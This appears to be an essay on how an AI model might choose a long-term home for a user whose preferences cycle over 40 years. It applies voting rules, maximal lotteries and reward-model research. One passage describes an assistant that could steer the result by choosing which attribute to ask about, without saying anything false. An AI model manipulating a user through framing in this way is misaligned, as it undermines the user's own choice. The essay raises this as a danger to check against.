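Allowing the assistant to reconsider makes things worse. Suppose that every year it compares the current home with one of the other two, picked at random, and moves the user if the user prefers the change in a majority of the 40 years. Exactly one of the other homes always beats the current one, so the user moves in about half of the years, or about 20 times in total, always from the flat to abroad, from abroad to the village and from the village back to the flat. Each move has majority support, but even the selves in the 75% majority would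 pay for a move about every second year.

### Voters who look ahead

Slices that could foresee all this might vote differently. *Condorcet Cycles?* (Roberts 2005) models voters with such foresight. At every date, forever, they choose by majority vote between the current option and one other, drawn at random. Each voter gets 1 for every year with their favourite option, 0 for every year with their least favourite, and m, between 0 and 1, for every year with the remaining one. A year's value is multiplied by δ, which is less than 1, for each year of delay. Voters care about the whole path that follows from a vote, and in equilibrium their expectations about later votes are correct.

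Roberts's three voters have the orders abc, bca and cab. His results apply to the home example because any two of these orders together cover at least 55% of the 40 years, so the four years with the order bac never decide a vote.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the abc slices value the village house at 0.7. They expect the user to stay in the village after moving there, which is worth 0.7 a year forever, or 7 in total after discounting. Keeping the flat gives them 1 this year, but a later vote may send the user abroad before the village house comes up again, so the total is about 6.7. The abc slices therefore vote for the village house, as do the bca and bac slices, and it wins with 75% of the vote. The user settles there for good, although a majority prefers the flat when the two are compared in isolation.

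In general, the village house can be a final choice if the abc slices value it at more than 1 − δ/2, which is 0.55 here. The flat can be one if the cab slices value it that highly, and the move abroad if the bca slices do. Any final choice is therefore a home that some slices regard as a good second best. If more than one home qualifies, the result depends on what the slices expect of one another. If none does, the user goes round the ordinary cycle. A reverse cycle is also possible when all three kinds of slice value their second choice at less than δ/2, or 0.45. In the reverse cycle, most slices lose immediately from each move but accept it for the sake of the next one.

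Looking ahead can also unsettle a choice that has no cycle. Suppose the orders are abc, cab and bac, with equal shares. The flat is never last, so the preferences are single-peaked, and the flat beats both other homes. Yet Roberts's results imply that it can't be the final choice if the cab slices value it at less than 0.55 and the bac slices at less than 0.45. Those slices would rather take turns with their favourites than live with a poor compromise. For some values, no set of expectations about future votes comes true unless voters may vote at random. Roberts shows that an option can't be unsettled in this way if it beats every lottery over the alternatives in a majority vote.

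The model suits a committee better than a person's successive slices. Roberts's voters live through every year and vote every time, but the slice that holds cab will not exist for decades, so the assistant would have to vote on its behalf and guess at m, which rankings don't reveal. The horizon is also only forty years, and in the last vote no voter has a future to consider, so the ordinary majorities return. The model does show that foresight alone doesn't single out one home.

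### Dropping the weakest majority

Social choice theorists have designed many rules for cycles, and they disagree about this user.

| Rule | Flat | Village house | Abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | Loses only by the 55% that the rule drops | Loses by 60% | Loses by 75% | Flat |
| Minimax (worst defeat) | 55% | 60% | 75% | Flat |
| Kemeny (disagreements in the best order with this home first) | 48 | 52 | 64 | Flat |
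| Borda (average points) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.80 | Village house |
| Plurality (share of first places) | 35% | 40% | 25% | Village house |
| Top cycle | In | In | In | All three |
| Maximal lottery | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% | A random draw |

Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down and skips any that would complete a circle. It accepts the 75% for the village house over abroad and the 60% for the flat over the village house, then skips the 55% for abroad over the flat, which leaves the order abc (flat, village house, abroad). Minimax, which picks the option with the smallest worst defeat, also chooses the flat. Kemeny's rule picks the order with the fewest disagreements, summed over every year and every pair. The order abc has 48 disagreements: 16 years on the flat and the village house, 10 on the village house and abroad, and 22 on abroad and the flat. The next best order, bca, has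 52.

When three options form a cycle, these rules all amount to ignoring the smallest majority. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2023) propose a method that explicitly discards the narrowest win in every cycle. They discuss a nine-voter election in which every candidate loses to another, and agree with the older rules that the candidate with the narrowest loss should win.

This assumes that a small majority is a weaker claim than a large one, which seems right when the shares are forecasts. If the user held abc instead of bca for just over two of the 40 years, the flat would beat both other homes. For the village house to do so, the user would have to rank it above the flat for more than four additional years. For the move abroad, they would have to rank it above the village house for more than ten additional years.

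In return, the assistant overrides the user's preference in 22 years when they would rather be abroad than in the flat. Its choice also depends on what else is for sale. If the village house sells before the user signs, the move abroad wins over the flat, although no slice has changed its mind about either. Holliday and Pacuit accept this kind of dependence. They object only when adding an option makes the previous winner lose even though the previous winner beats the new option. Here the village house beats the move abroad, so their objection doesn't apply.

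These rules can also give the same answer for two parts of a life and a different one for the whole. Suppose the user is 42, and since age 20 has held acb for 12 years and cab for 10. The flat beats both other homes over those 22 years, and the rules also choose it for the next 40. But over all 62 years, the move abroad beats the flat and the village house by 32 to 30 each, so it is the Condorcet winner. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, recall a 1978 theorem that no ordinary, non-random rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also avoid such reversals. With three options, nine voters are enough to produce the conflict.

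### Counting points or first places

The Borda count gives a home 2 points for each year in first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and divides the total by 40. The village house wins because it is last only in the cab years. The rule assumes that the step from first to second place matters as much as the step from second to third in every slice. It avoids the reversal between parts of a life because it adds points across years.

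The Borda count ignores the circular part of the majorities. The flat leads the village house by 20 percentage points, the village house leads abroad by 50, and abroad leads the flat by 10. Zwicker's method splits each lead into a circular part, which is the average of the three leads (26.7), and a remainder. The remainders are −6.7 for the flat against the village house, +23.3 for the village house against abroad, and −16.7 for abroad against the flat. The Borda count depends only on these remainders, so it ranks the village house above the flat, against a majority of 24 years to 16 (60%). One can defend this by arguing that the circular part favours no home over any other, but then the assistant must be willing to overrule such a majority even when the cycle is the only thing wrong with it.

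Adding an option can also easily change the Borda winner. Suppose the assistant adds a second city flat that is slightly worse than the first, so every slice ranks it just below the first. With four options and points from 3 to 0, the first flat now averages 2.05, the village house 1.55 and the move abroad 1.35. The choice switches from the village house to the first flat, even though the added flat is not any slice's top choice.

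Plurality has the opposite fault. It counts only first choices, so the village house wins with 40%. If there were two similar village houses, and the bca slices preferred one and the bac slices the other, the vote would split 30% to 10% and the flat would win with 35%. A run-off between the two leading homes would help here, since the flat beats the village house 60% to 40%, but in other cases a run-off can eliminate a Condorcet winner.

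### Leaving the choice to chance

The top cycle is the smallest set of options that each beat everything outside it. For this user it contains all three homes, so it excludes only other homes that lose to all three. When no Condorcet winner exists, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, pick a member of this set at random. The rule assumes nothing about the size of majorities, but it can pick an option that every slice ranks below another. If equal shares of the slices have the orders abcd, dabc and cdab, the set contains all four options, so the rule can pick b even though every slice prefers a.

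A *maximal lottery* uses the size of the majorities to set the chances. It is a lottery that no other lottery beats on average, when one compares a draw from each and counts the lead of one over the other. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Fishburn developed it independently in 1984. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%. In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the lead in the comparison between the other two:

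- The flat gets 50/80, or 62.5%, from the lead of the village house over abroad.
- The village house gets 10/80, or 12.5%, from the lead of abroad over the flat.
- Abroad gets 20/80, or 25%, from the lead of the flat over the village house.

One can check this by comparing the lottery with the flat. The lottery picks the village house 12.5% of the time, which trails the flat by 20 points, and the home abroad 25% of the time, which leads the flat by 10. Weighted by these probabilities, the two margins cancel out, and the same happens against the other two homes. The village house does badly because the flat, the most likely draw, beats it.

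The main argument for maximal lotteries, from Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper, is that no other rule satisfies two requirements under a few mild background conditions. If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, it must also be a choice of the groups combined. Near-copies of an option must share that option's chance in the proportions they would get if they were the only options. Adding a second, nearly identical city flat would therefore leave the chances of the village house and the move abroad unchanged.

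The drawback is that the assistant decides a 40-year commitment by chance. Whichever home it draws, most of the user's slices prefer another, as they would under any other rule. The chances also depend heavily on the forecast. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that they can shift with small changes in the majorities even when every comparison keeps its winner. If one year of bca becomes abc, the village house's chance falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. If slightly more than two years do, the flat's chance rises from 62.5% to 100%.

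A random process can approach the same proportions without calculating them. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) describe an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, and the option they prefer becomes the decision for that round. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and returns both. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. With enough balls and few random labels, the decisions over many rounds approach the maximal lottery. Voters may arrive, leave and change their minds along the way. An assistant could use this process for a weekly choice, such as where the user spends Saturday. For a home, it would mean about 25 years in the flat, 10 abroad and 5 in the village, with constant moves between them.

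If the assistant has to decide by counting years, the flat seems the best choice. Its only defeat is the narrowest in the cycle and the most likely to result from a forecasting error, and the maximal lottery also favours it. But the case is weak, since the village house has a small lead in the Borda count and the flat is the user's favourite home in only 14 of the 40 years.

### Why every rule gives something up

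*On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) shows that no voting rule meets four conditions more widely than majority rule does. The rule must treat all voters alike. It must treat all options alike, which includes ranking any two of them only by how voters rank those two. It must never rank an option above one that everyone prefers, and it must always produce a transitive ranking, apart from ties at isolated shares. If any rule meets these conditions for a given set of permitted orders, majority rule does too. For any rule that differs from majority rule, there is also a set of orders for which majority rule meets the conditions and that rule doesn't. The paper models voters as a continuum, so the result applies directly to shares of time.

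Suppose some rule met all the conditions for every division of a life between the three rotated orders abc, bca and cab, and that under this rule 10% of voters lose to 90%. Suppose also that abc has a share of 10%, bca 10% and cab 80%. Only the abc voters prefer a to c, so c must rank above a. Only the bca voters prefer b to a, so a must rank above b. By transitivity, c ranks above b, so the 20% who prefer b to c lose. With shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, the same steps show that 30% lose. Repeating the argument eventually shows that 90% of voters lose to 10%, which contradicts the assumption that 10% lose to 90%.

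A rule that lets the 10% win fails in the same way. A rule that declares a tie also fails. If 10% of the slices rank the homes abc and 90% rank them bca, the rule must tie a with both b and c, and therefore b with c, even though every slice prefers b to c.

For this user, each rule in the table therefore breaks some condition that majority rule would have met if the user's orders had ruled out cycles. For example, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) require that a winning option still win after a losing option drops out. If the flat wins, dropping the village house leaves the flat to lose to the move abroad. If the village house wins, dropping the move abroad leaves it to lose to the flat. If the move abroad wins, dropping the flat leaves it to lose to the village house. So no single choice meets this condition, as long as the majority decides between the last two homes. The top cycle and the maximal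 lottery avoid the problem only by not naming one home.

The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up, and some of them are less compelling for a person than for an electorate. Citizens can demand equal votes, but it's much less obvious that a user's years must count equally. When Dasgupta and Maskin relax that condition, weighted majority rules are as robust as simple majority. If the abc years, which include the present, counted only 30% more than the others, the flat would beat both other homes. Treating all options alike is also questionable when one of them is much harder to undo. If the rule may favour some options in advance, the robust rule follows a fixed order of precedence and departs from it only when all voters agree. The user's slices aren't unanimous about any two homes, so the assistant would choose the home at the top of the list. Both changes end the cycle, but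 whoever sets the weights or writes the list then makes the real decision.

### What language-model training does with cycles

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model on people's judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. People disagree, so their pooled comparisons can contain Condorcet cycles.

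Scores can't represent a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, C can't score higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward model can match the majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that if each person draws a ranking independently at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even when some answers are more popular than others. This second result doesn't carry over to one person's slices, because their rankings aren't independent. If the person's priorities shift steadily between two values, the majorities won't cycle, however many homes are for sale.

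*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual way of fitting the scores ranks answers by the Borda count, given complete data and a separate score for each answer. A reward model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair of homes would therefore choose the village house, and near-copies would affect its ranking in the same way as they affect the Borda count. Some developers first replace each split opinion with the majority's answer. The scores then rank options by the number of comparisons they win. Each home wins exactly one here, so the top choice would depend on chance details of training.

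*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model was trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons and then asked for its favourite colour. The comparisons came from a population divided equally between three rotated orders of red, green and blue. After standard training, the model answered green every time, although the three colours had equal support. A method that compares the model's answers with each other, instead of scoring them, gave each colour about a third of the time, as the maximal lottery requires. The paper also proves that a family of such methods, known as Nash learning from human feedback, aims at maximal lotteries. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) pursues a related goal for judgments on several criteria at once, where the judgments on each criterion may be circular. It looks for the model that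 does best against whichever rival is hardest for it to beat.

Other work tries to describe the cycle or remove it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part, much as Zwicker did for votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) measures how much cycles prevent any score from fitting the preferences, and gives less weight to cycles whose narrowest majority is close to 50%. The user's cycle would get little weight, because its narrowest majority is 55%. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as errors in measuring a true ranking, but acknowledges that this fails when the cycles are genuine. For a person, this approach suits spurious rankings that come from tired or careless answers, but not phases of ten years or more.

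*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the closest parallel to a person with slices. It tries to explain a single language model's circular choices by treating the model as a "parliament of thoughts", several consistent orderings whose weighted combination produces each answer, and compares this with one ordering plus noise. This supports the idea that one agent can cycle for the same reason a group does, but it leaves open what anyone acting for such an agent should choose.

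Lotteries work badly for a commitment such as choosing a home. When a language model answers the same question for thousands of people, a lottery gives each opinion a share of the answers, but this user gets only one draw. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a consistent ranking, because otherwise it would be "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". Personalised training, which Halpern and colleagues also survey, makes a similar assumption by giving each user their own reward function, but no such function agrees with the majorities among this user's slices over 40 years.

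Halpern and colleagues describe another response to disagreement, which is to train several models for people with different views and give each person the one that fits. The equivalent for this user would be to move whenever their preferences change, spending 14 years in the flat, 16 in the village and 10 abroad. Every slice would live in its favourite home, just as Jim's adviser always gets the nearest meeting place, and the cycle would no longer matter.

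## Weighing, asking and waiting instead of counting votes

Moving house at every change of mind avoids the cycle, but it is expensive, and some commitments don't allow it. If the user has to choose one home for all 40 years, the assistant can still weigh how strongly each slice cares instead of counting votes. Suppose the user ranks the flat (a) first, the village house (b) second and the move abroad (c) last for the first 14 years, then ranks them bca for 12 years, cab for 10 and bac for the last 4.

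### Adding up strengths of preference

The assistant scores each home for every year and adds up each home's scores. The totals can't form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. The scores in the table are invented.

| Scores per year | Flat | Village house | Abroad | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice gives 10 to its favourite, 5 to its second choice and 0 to its last | 210 | 230 | 160 | Village house |
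| As in the top row, but the abc slice gives the village house only 2 | 210 | 188 | 160 | Flat |
| As in the top row, but the cab slice gives the move abroad 20 | 210 | 230 | 260 | Abroad |

The rankings are the same in all three rows, so the majorities are too. Which home wins depends on information in the scores that a vote ignores. In the top row, where the scores are equally spaced, the result is the same as the Borda count's.

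This is why Pettigrew rejects combining rankings when strengths of preference are available. He compares two groups of three voters. In the first group, the voters value a at 10, 4 and 7 and b at 1, 5 and 3. In the second, they value a at 5, 1 and 6 and b at 4, 10 and 4. Two of the three voters prefer a in both groups, but a has the higher average in the first group (7 to 3) and b has the higher average in the second (6 to 4).

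His own rule takes a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves attach to each outcome. It then weights the outcomes by how probable the present self thinks they are, so the other selves' values count but their beliefs about the facts do not. He argues that no self can complain if the person uses their best current judgement of the facts, but a self can complain if the person considers only their present tastes.

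The rule also works for choices that determine which slices will exist, because it scores each outcome using only the values of the selves who would live through it. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation, currently values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. Suppose past selves get no weight and the present self gets weight α. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

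### A common scale for different slices

The main objection to adding strengths is that nobody knows whether ten points at age thirty mean as much as ten points at age sixty. Measuring strength within one slice is fairly easy. The assistant can ask what chance of getting the flat, and otherwise moving abroad, would be as good as getting the village house for certain. If the answer is 40%, the village house lies 40% of the way from the move abroad to the flat on that slice's scale.

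This doesn't show how large that whole distance is compared with another slice's. If one slice's scores all double, its influence on the total doubles too. Adding three points to all of a slice's scores doesn't change the ranking here, since every home gains equally, but it can when the choice determines which selves will exist. If all the scores of Aneri's later police self were six points lower, that self would score police work 4 instead of 10, and conservation would win whatever the value of α, even though the police self would still prefer police work to conservation by as much as before.

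One solution is to score every slice's worst option 0 and its best 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive rules of this kind from conditions close to Arrow's. In their opening example, four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A vote chooses x by four to one. Choosing better requires knowing how the difference between x and y compares with other possible outcomes, and Arrow's conditions exclude that information. Peitler and Schlag show that relaxing either of two conditions leaves only one rule, which adds up scores scaled from 0 to 1. Depending on which condition is relaxed, the scale is set by the options on offer or by all possible options.

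They apply scaling across the available options to the case of one person who spreads consumption over a lifetime. If no self cares about what happened before its time, the rule recommends consumption that rises with age, because late consumption also pleases the earlier selves who look forward to it.

For the user choosing among three homes, scaling across the options on offer brings the cycle back as soon as the assistant compares homes in pairs. Each slice then gives 1 to one home and 0 to the other, so the total is a count of years and the majorities are the same as before. With all three homes on offer and second choices at 0.5, the village house wins, but if the move abroad then becomes unavailable, the flat wins.

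Scaling across all possible options avoids this, but someone has to decide what is possible. Suppose the assistant thinks of a dream house that the bca slice would like as far above the village house as the village house is above the flat. No other slice would like it more than its favourite or less than its last choice, so only the bca slice's scores change. The dream house now scores 1, the village house 0.5, the move abroad 0.25 and the flat 0. The village house's total over the 40 years falls from 23 to 17, and the flat wins with 21, even though nobody can buy the dream house. Pettigrew makes the same objection with Michael, who imagines worse and worse horrors. Each new worst outcome gets the score of 0, which raises his score for a lemon ice cream.

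Pettigrew suggests that a person compare a change over time with a difference at one time. At sixty, for example, the user might judge that their liking for the flat has fallen since forty-five by as much as they preferred it to the village house at forty-five. Two such judgements about different outcomes put both selves on one scale. This method seems reasonable for someone looking back, if their memory is good. But the assistant has to choose today, when three of the user's four slices are forecasts and nobody can yet make the comparison.

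Adding strengths can also overrule a unanimous preference. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni consider seeing a film that is either a biography or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75% sure that it is the film she would like, so each expects a value of 1 from going, compared with 0 for staying at home. But the average of their values is −1 for either film, so adding up their values favours staying at home. Pettigrew does not think every agreement deserves respect, since these two agree for incompatible reasons. But he worries that the answer changes with the level of detail, because an assistant that treated "the film" as a single outcome would send them to the cinema. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any self will ever care about, which would be hard to do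 in a forecast covering 40 years.

The assistant can still check how much its answer depends on guesses. If the later slices score the homes 10, 5 and 0, the village house wins as long as today's slice, the only one the assistant can ask, gives it more than about 3.6 out of 10.

### Giving the latest slice more weight

Another approach keeps the vote but gives more weight to recent slices. Suppose each slice counts at most half as much as the next. If the latest has a weight of 1, the ones before it have at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to less than 1. The latest slice therefore has more than half the total weight and decides every comparison. With only three slices, it keeps its majority as long as each slice counts less than about 62% as much as the next, the ratio x at which x + x² = 1. Above that ratio, three rotated orders form a cycle again.

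Discounting by the year can look much milder but have the same effect. If each year counts 16% less than the next, the last four of the 40 years have just over half of the weight. The bac slice then decides the result alone, and the user gets the village house. The cycle disappears only because the other 36 years no longer affect the result, which makes the latest slice a dictator in Arrow's sense.

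A smaller advantage for one slice can end the cycle while the others still count. *Choosing for changing selves I*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, suggests that a person may give their present values a bit more weight while still owing something to their past and future selves. The flat wins when the abc years get a 30% advantage, which still leaves the other slices with 59% of the weight. With an advantage of only 20%, the cycle remains. The only apparent reason to choose 30% over 20% is that it gives a result. Pettigrew finds that rationality places few limits on the weights, and he doesn't derive exact numbers from his preference for selves closely connected to the present one.

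### Serving the current self or the final one

Some current work on AI assistants considers only the user's current self. In HorizonBench, a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, the correct answer is by definition the one that fits the user's current preference, and the user's earlier preference is among the wrong answers. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice. The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. The best of the 25 models tested answered 52.8% correctly, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

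An assistant can sensibly follow the user's current preference about the style of an answer, since the user reads it now and can ask for a different style tomorrow. But the current preference is a poor guide to a 40-year commitment. An assistant that followed it would choose the flat, which the user will rank last for 12 years.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, look from the other end. Among other conditions, they require that the person's final preferences not reject the course that events have taken, beyond some tolerated level of dissatisfaction. For this user, the answer depends on when the assistant stops the clock:

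- After 26 years, the user's current order is bca, which favours the village house.
- After 36 years, it is cab, which favours the move abroad.
- After 40 years, it is bac, which favours the village house again.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their standard depends on the horizon. They mention endorsement over a longer window as an alternative and say they chose a fixed end point for simplicity.

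The choice itself can also produce the final approval. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for government nudges, which a nudge passes if people would judge themselves better off. L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can pass by changing the values of the people who then judge it. Likewise, an assistant that moved the user abroad might have the user's approval after 40 years because the move had changed the user's values. Kanwal and Tran respond to this kind of problem with separate limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences compared with some baseline.

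### Asking and discussing

If the rankings can change, reflection might remove the cycle. The best evidence on this comes from groups. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine deliberative polls, which together asked people to rank options on 13 issues. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. They answer the same questions before and after. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line.

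That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on seven issues that had received little public attention, mostly electricity policy in Texas, and by 12 on three that had received moderate attention. It didn't rise at all on three prominent issues, such as the future of the British monarchy. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that participants were learning and not only copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

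People came to agree more on what the choice was about. For energy, the researchers describe how people might notice that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, place them on a line from one to the other, and then prefer sources closer to their favourite. Agreement on first choices, however, rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

All 13 issues in the polls had a Condorcet winner before discussion, so the polls don't show discussion ending a cycle. Discussion changed the winner on eight of them. Even after discussion, the share of rankings that fitted one line ranged from 33% to 81%.

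List and colleagues remark that people could go through the same steps by thinking alone, but they didn't test this. For the user with three homes, the best line runs from the flat through the village house to the move abroad. It fits 75% of the years, all except the cab slice, when the user ranks the village house last. The user won't hold cab for another 26 years, so reflecting today could change that ranking only if the user kept the same way of seeing the choice until then. A person may do this better than a group, whose members have to persuade one another, but there is no evidence either way.

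The assistant's wording could also decide the result if all the slices adopt whichever line it suggests, keep their first choices, and change the rest of their rankings only where the line requires it.

| What the assistant asks about | The homes in order | Changed rankings | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from old friends | Flat, village house, abroad | cab becomes cba | Village house |
| How lively the place is | Village house, flat, abroad | bca becomes bac | Flat |
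| Size of the garden | Flat, abroad, village house | abc becomes acb, bac becomes bca | Abroad |

No home is the favourite for more than 40% of the years, so the median favourite is always the home in the middle of the line, and that home wins each time. An assistant could therefore get any result by choosing what to ask about, without saying anything false.

Honest assistants can create this danger too. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when a doctor tells them how many patients survive than when the doctor tells them how many die. No wording is neutral, but the assistant can ask about distance, liveliness and gardens in turn and see whether the user's ranking stays the same. If it changes, the assistant should show the user all the answers,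 since the user may know which of the three matters most.

### Waiting, or deciding only part of the question

The assistant often doesn't have to settle all 40 years at once. When a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, Kanwal and Tran recommend that a system protect the person's future options instead of committing to a goal that may be mistaken.

In the example, the user prefers the flat throughout the first 14 years, so it wins that period unanimously. The remaining 26 years consist of 12 years of bca, 10 of cab and 4 of bac. If only those years count, the village house beats each of the other homes by 16 years to 10, so there is no cycle. The user doesn't have to wait the full 14 years, because the flat's lead over the village house shrinks as the abc years pass. After just over eight years, the village house is the Condorcet winner for the time that remains.

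This assumes that each slice cares only about where it lives. If the abc slice also has wishes about where the user lives in old age, and those wishes still count, waiting changes nothing. The sequence of the phases also matters. If the four bac years came first, the three rotated orders would still have 14, 12 and 10 years left, and the cycle would persist.

The table uses the scores 10, 5 and 0 to compare waiting with committing now.

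| Plan | Total score | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Village house for 40 years | 230 | 0 |
| Flat for 8 years, then village house | 270 | 1 |
| Flat for 14 years, then village house | 300 | 1 |
| Flat for 26 years, then abroad | 240 | 1 |
| Flat for 14 years, village house for 12, then abroad | 360 | 2 |
| A move whenever the favourite changes | 400 | 3 |

Moving every time is best if each move subtracts less than 40 points, the loss from spending four years in the least-liked home instead of the favourite. Two moves are best if each subtracts between 40 and 60 points, and one is best if it subtracts between 60 and 70. Above 70, it is best to take the village house at once and stay. Committing early may also save money. If a 40-year contract saves the equivalent of two points a year, the village house scores 310 and beats every other plan when a move subtracts more than 30 points.

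Splitting the span gives some power to whoever chooses the dates. If the assistant splits it after 26 years, each part contains only two orders, so neither can have a cycle. The flat wins the first part by 14 years to 12, and the move abroad wins the second by 10 to 4. This plan scores only 240 because the user spends 16 years in their least favourite home. A split after 14 years, when the user's preferences change, scores 300.

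While the user waits, the village house may sell, and then the move abroad beats the flat by 22 years to 4 over the last 26 years. The user may also grow attached to the flat. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak, so a temporary home can become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

### An order for trying these

It seems best to begin with whatever leaves the most open, because later slices can then speak for themselves.

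1. The assistant checks whether one home really has to serve the whole span. It needs to know what a move costs, what an early commitment would save, and which homes might disappear in the meantime.
2. It settles any part of the question that has a Condorcet winner, such as where to live for the next 14 years. This requires a forecast of the user's rankings and of roughly when they will change.
3. If a single commitment is unavoidable, it asks the user to rank the homes under several descriptions and to say how much worse the second choice is than the first. It needs the user's time, and it learns only about today's slice.
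4. It adds up the strengths, using a range of guesses for the later slices. This needs a common scale. If the same home wins across the whole range, that is a good reason to choose it. If not, the totals reflect the assistant's guesses more than the user's preferences.
5. It returns to the votes and drops the narrowest majority, which requires only rankings and dates. This gives the flat, and the assistant should tell the user that they will probably prefer living abroad to living there in 22 of the 40 years.
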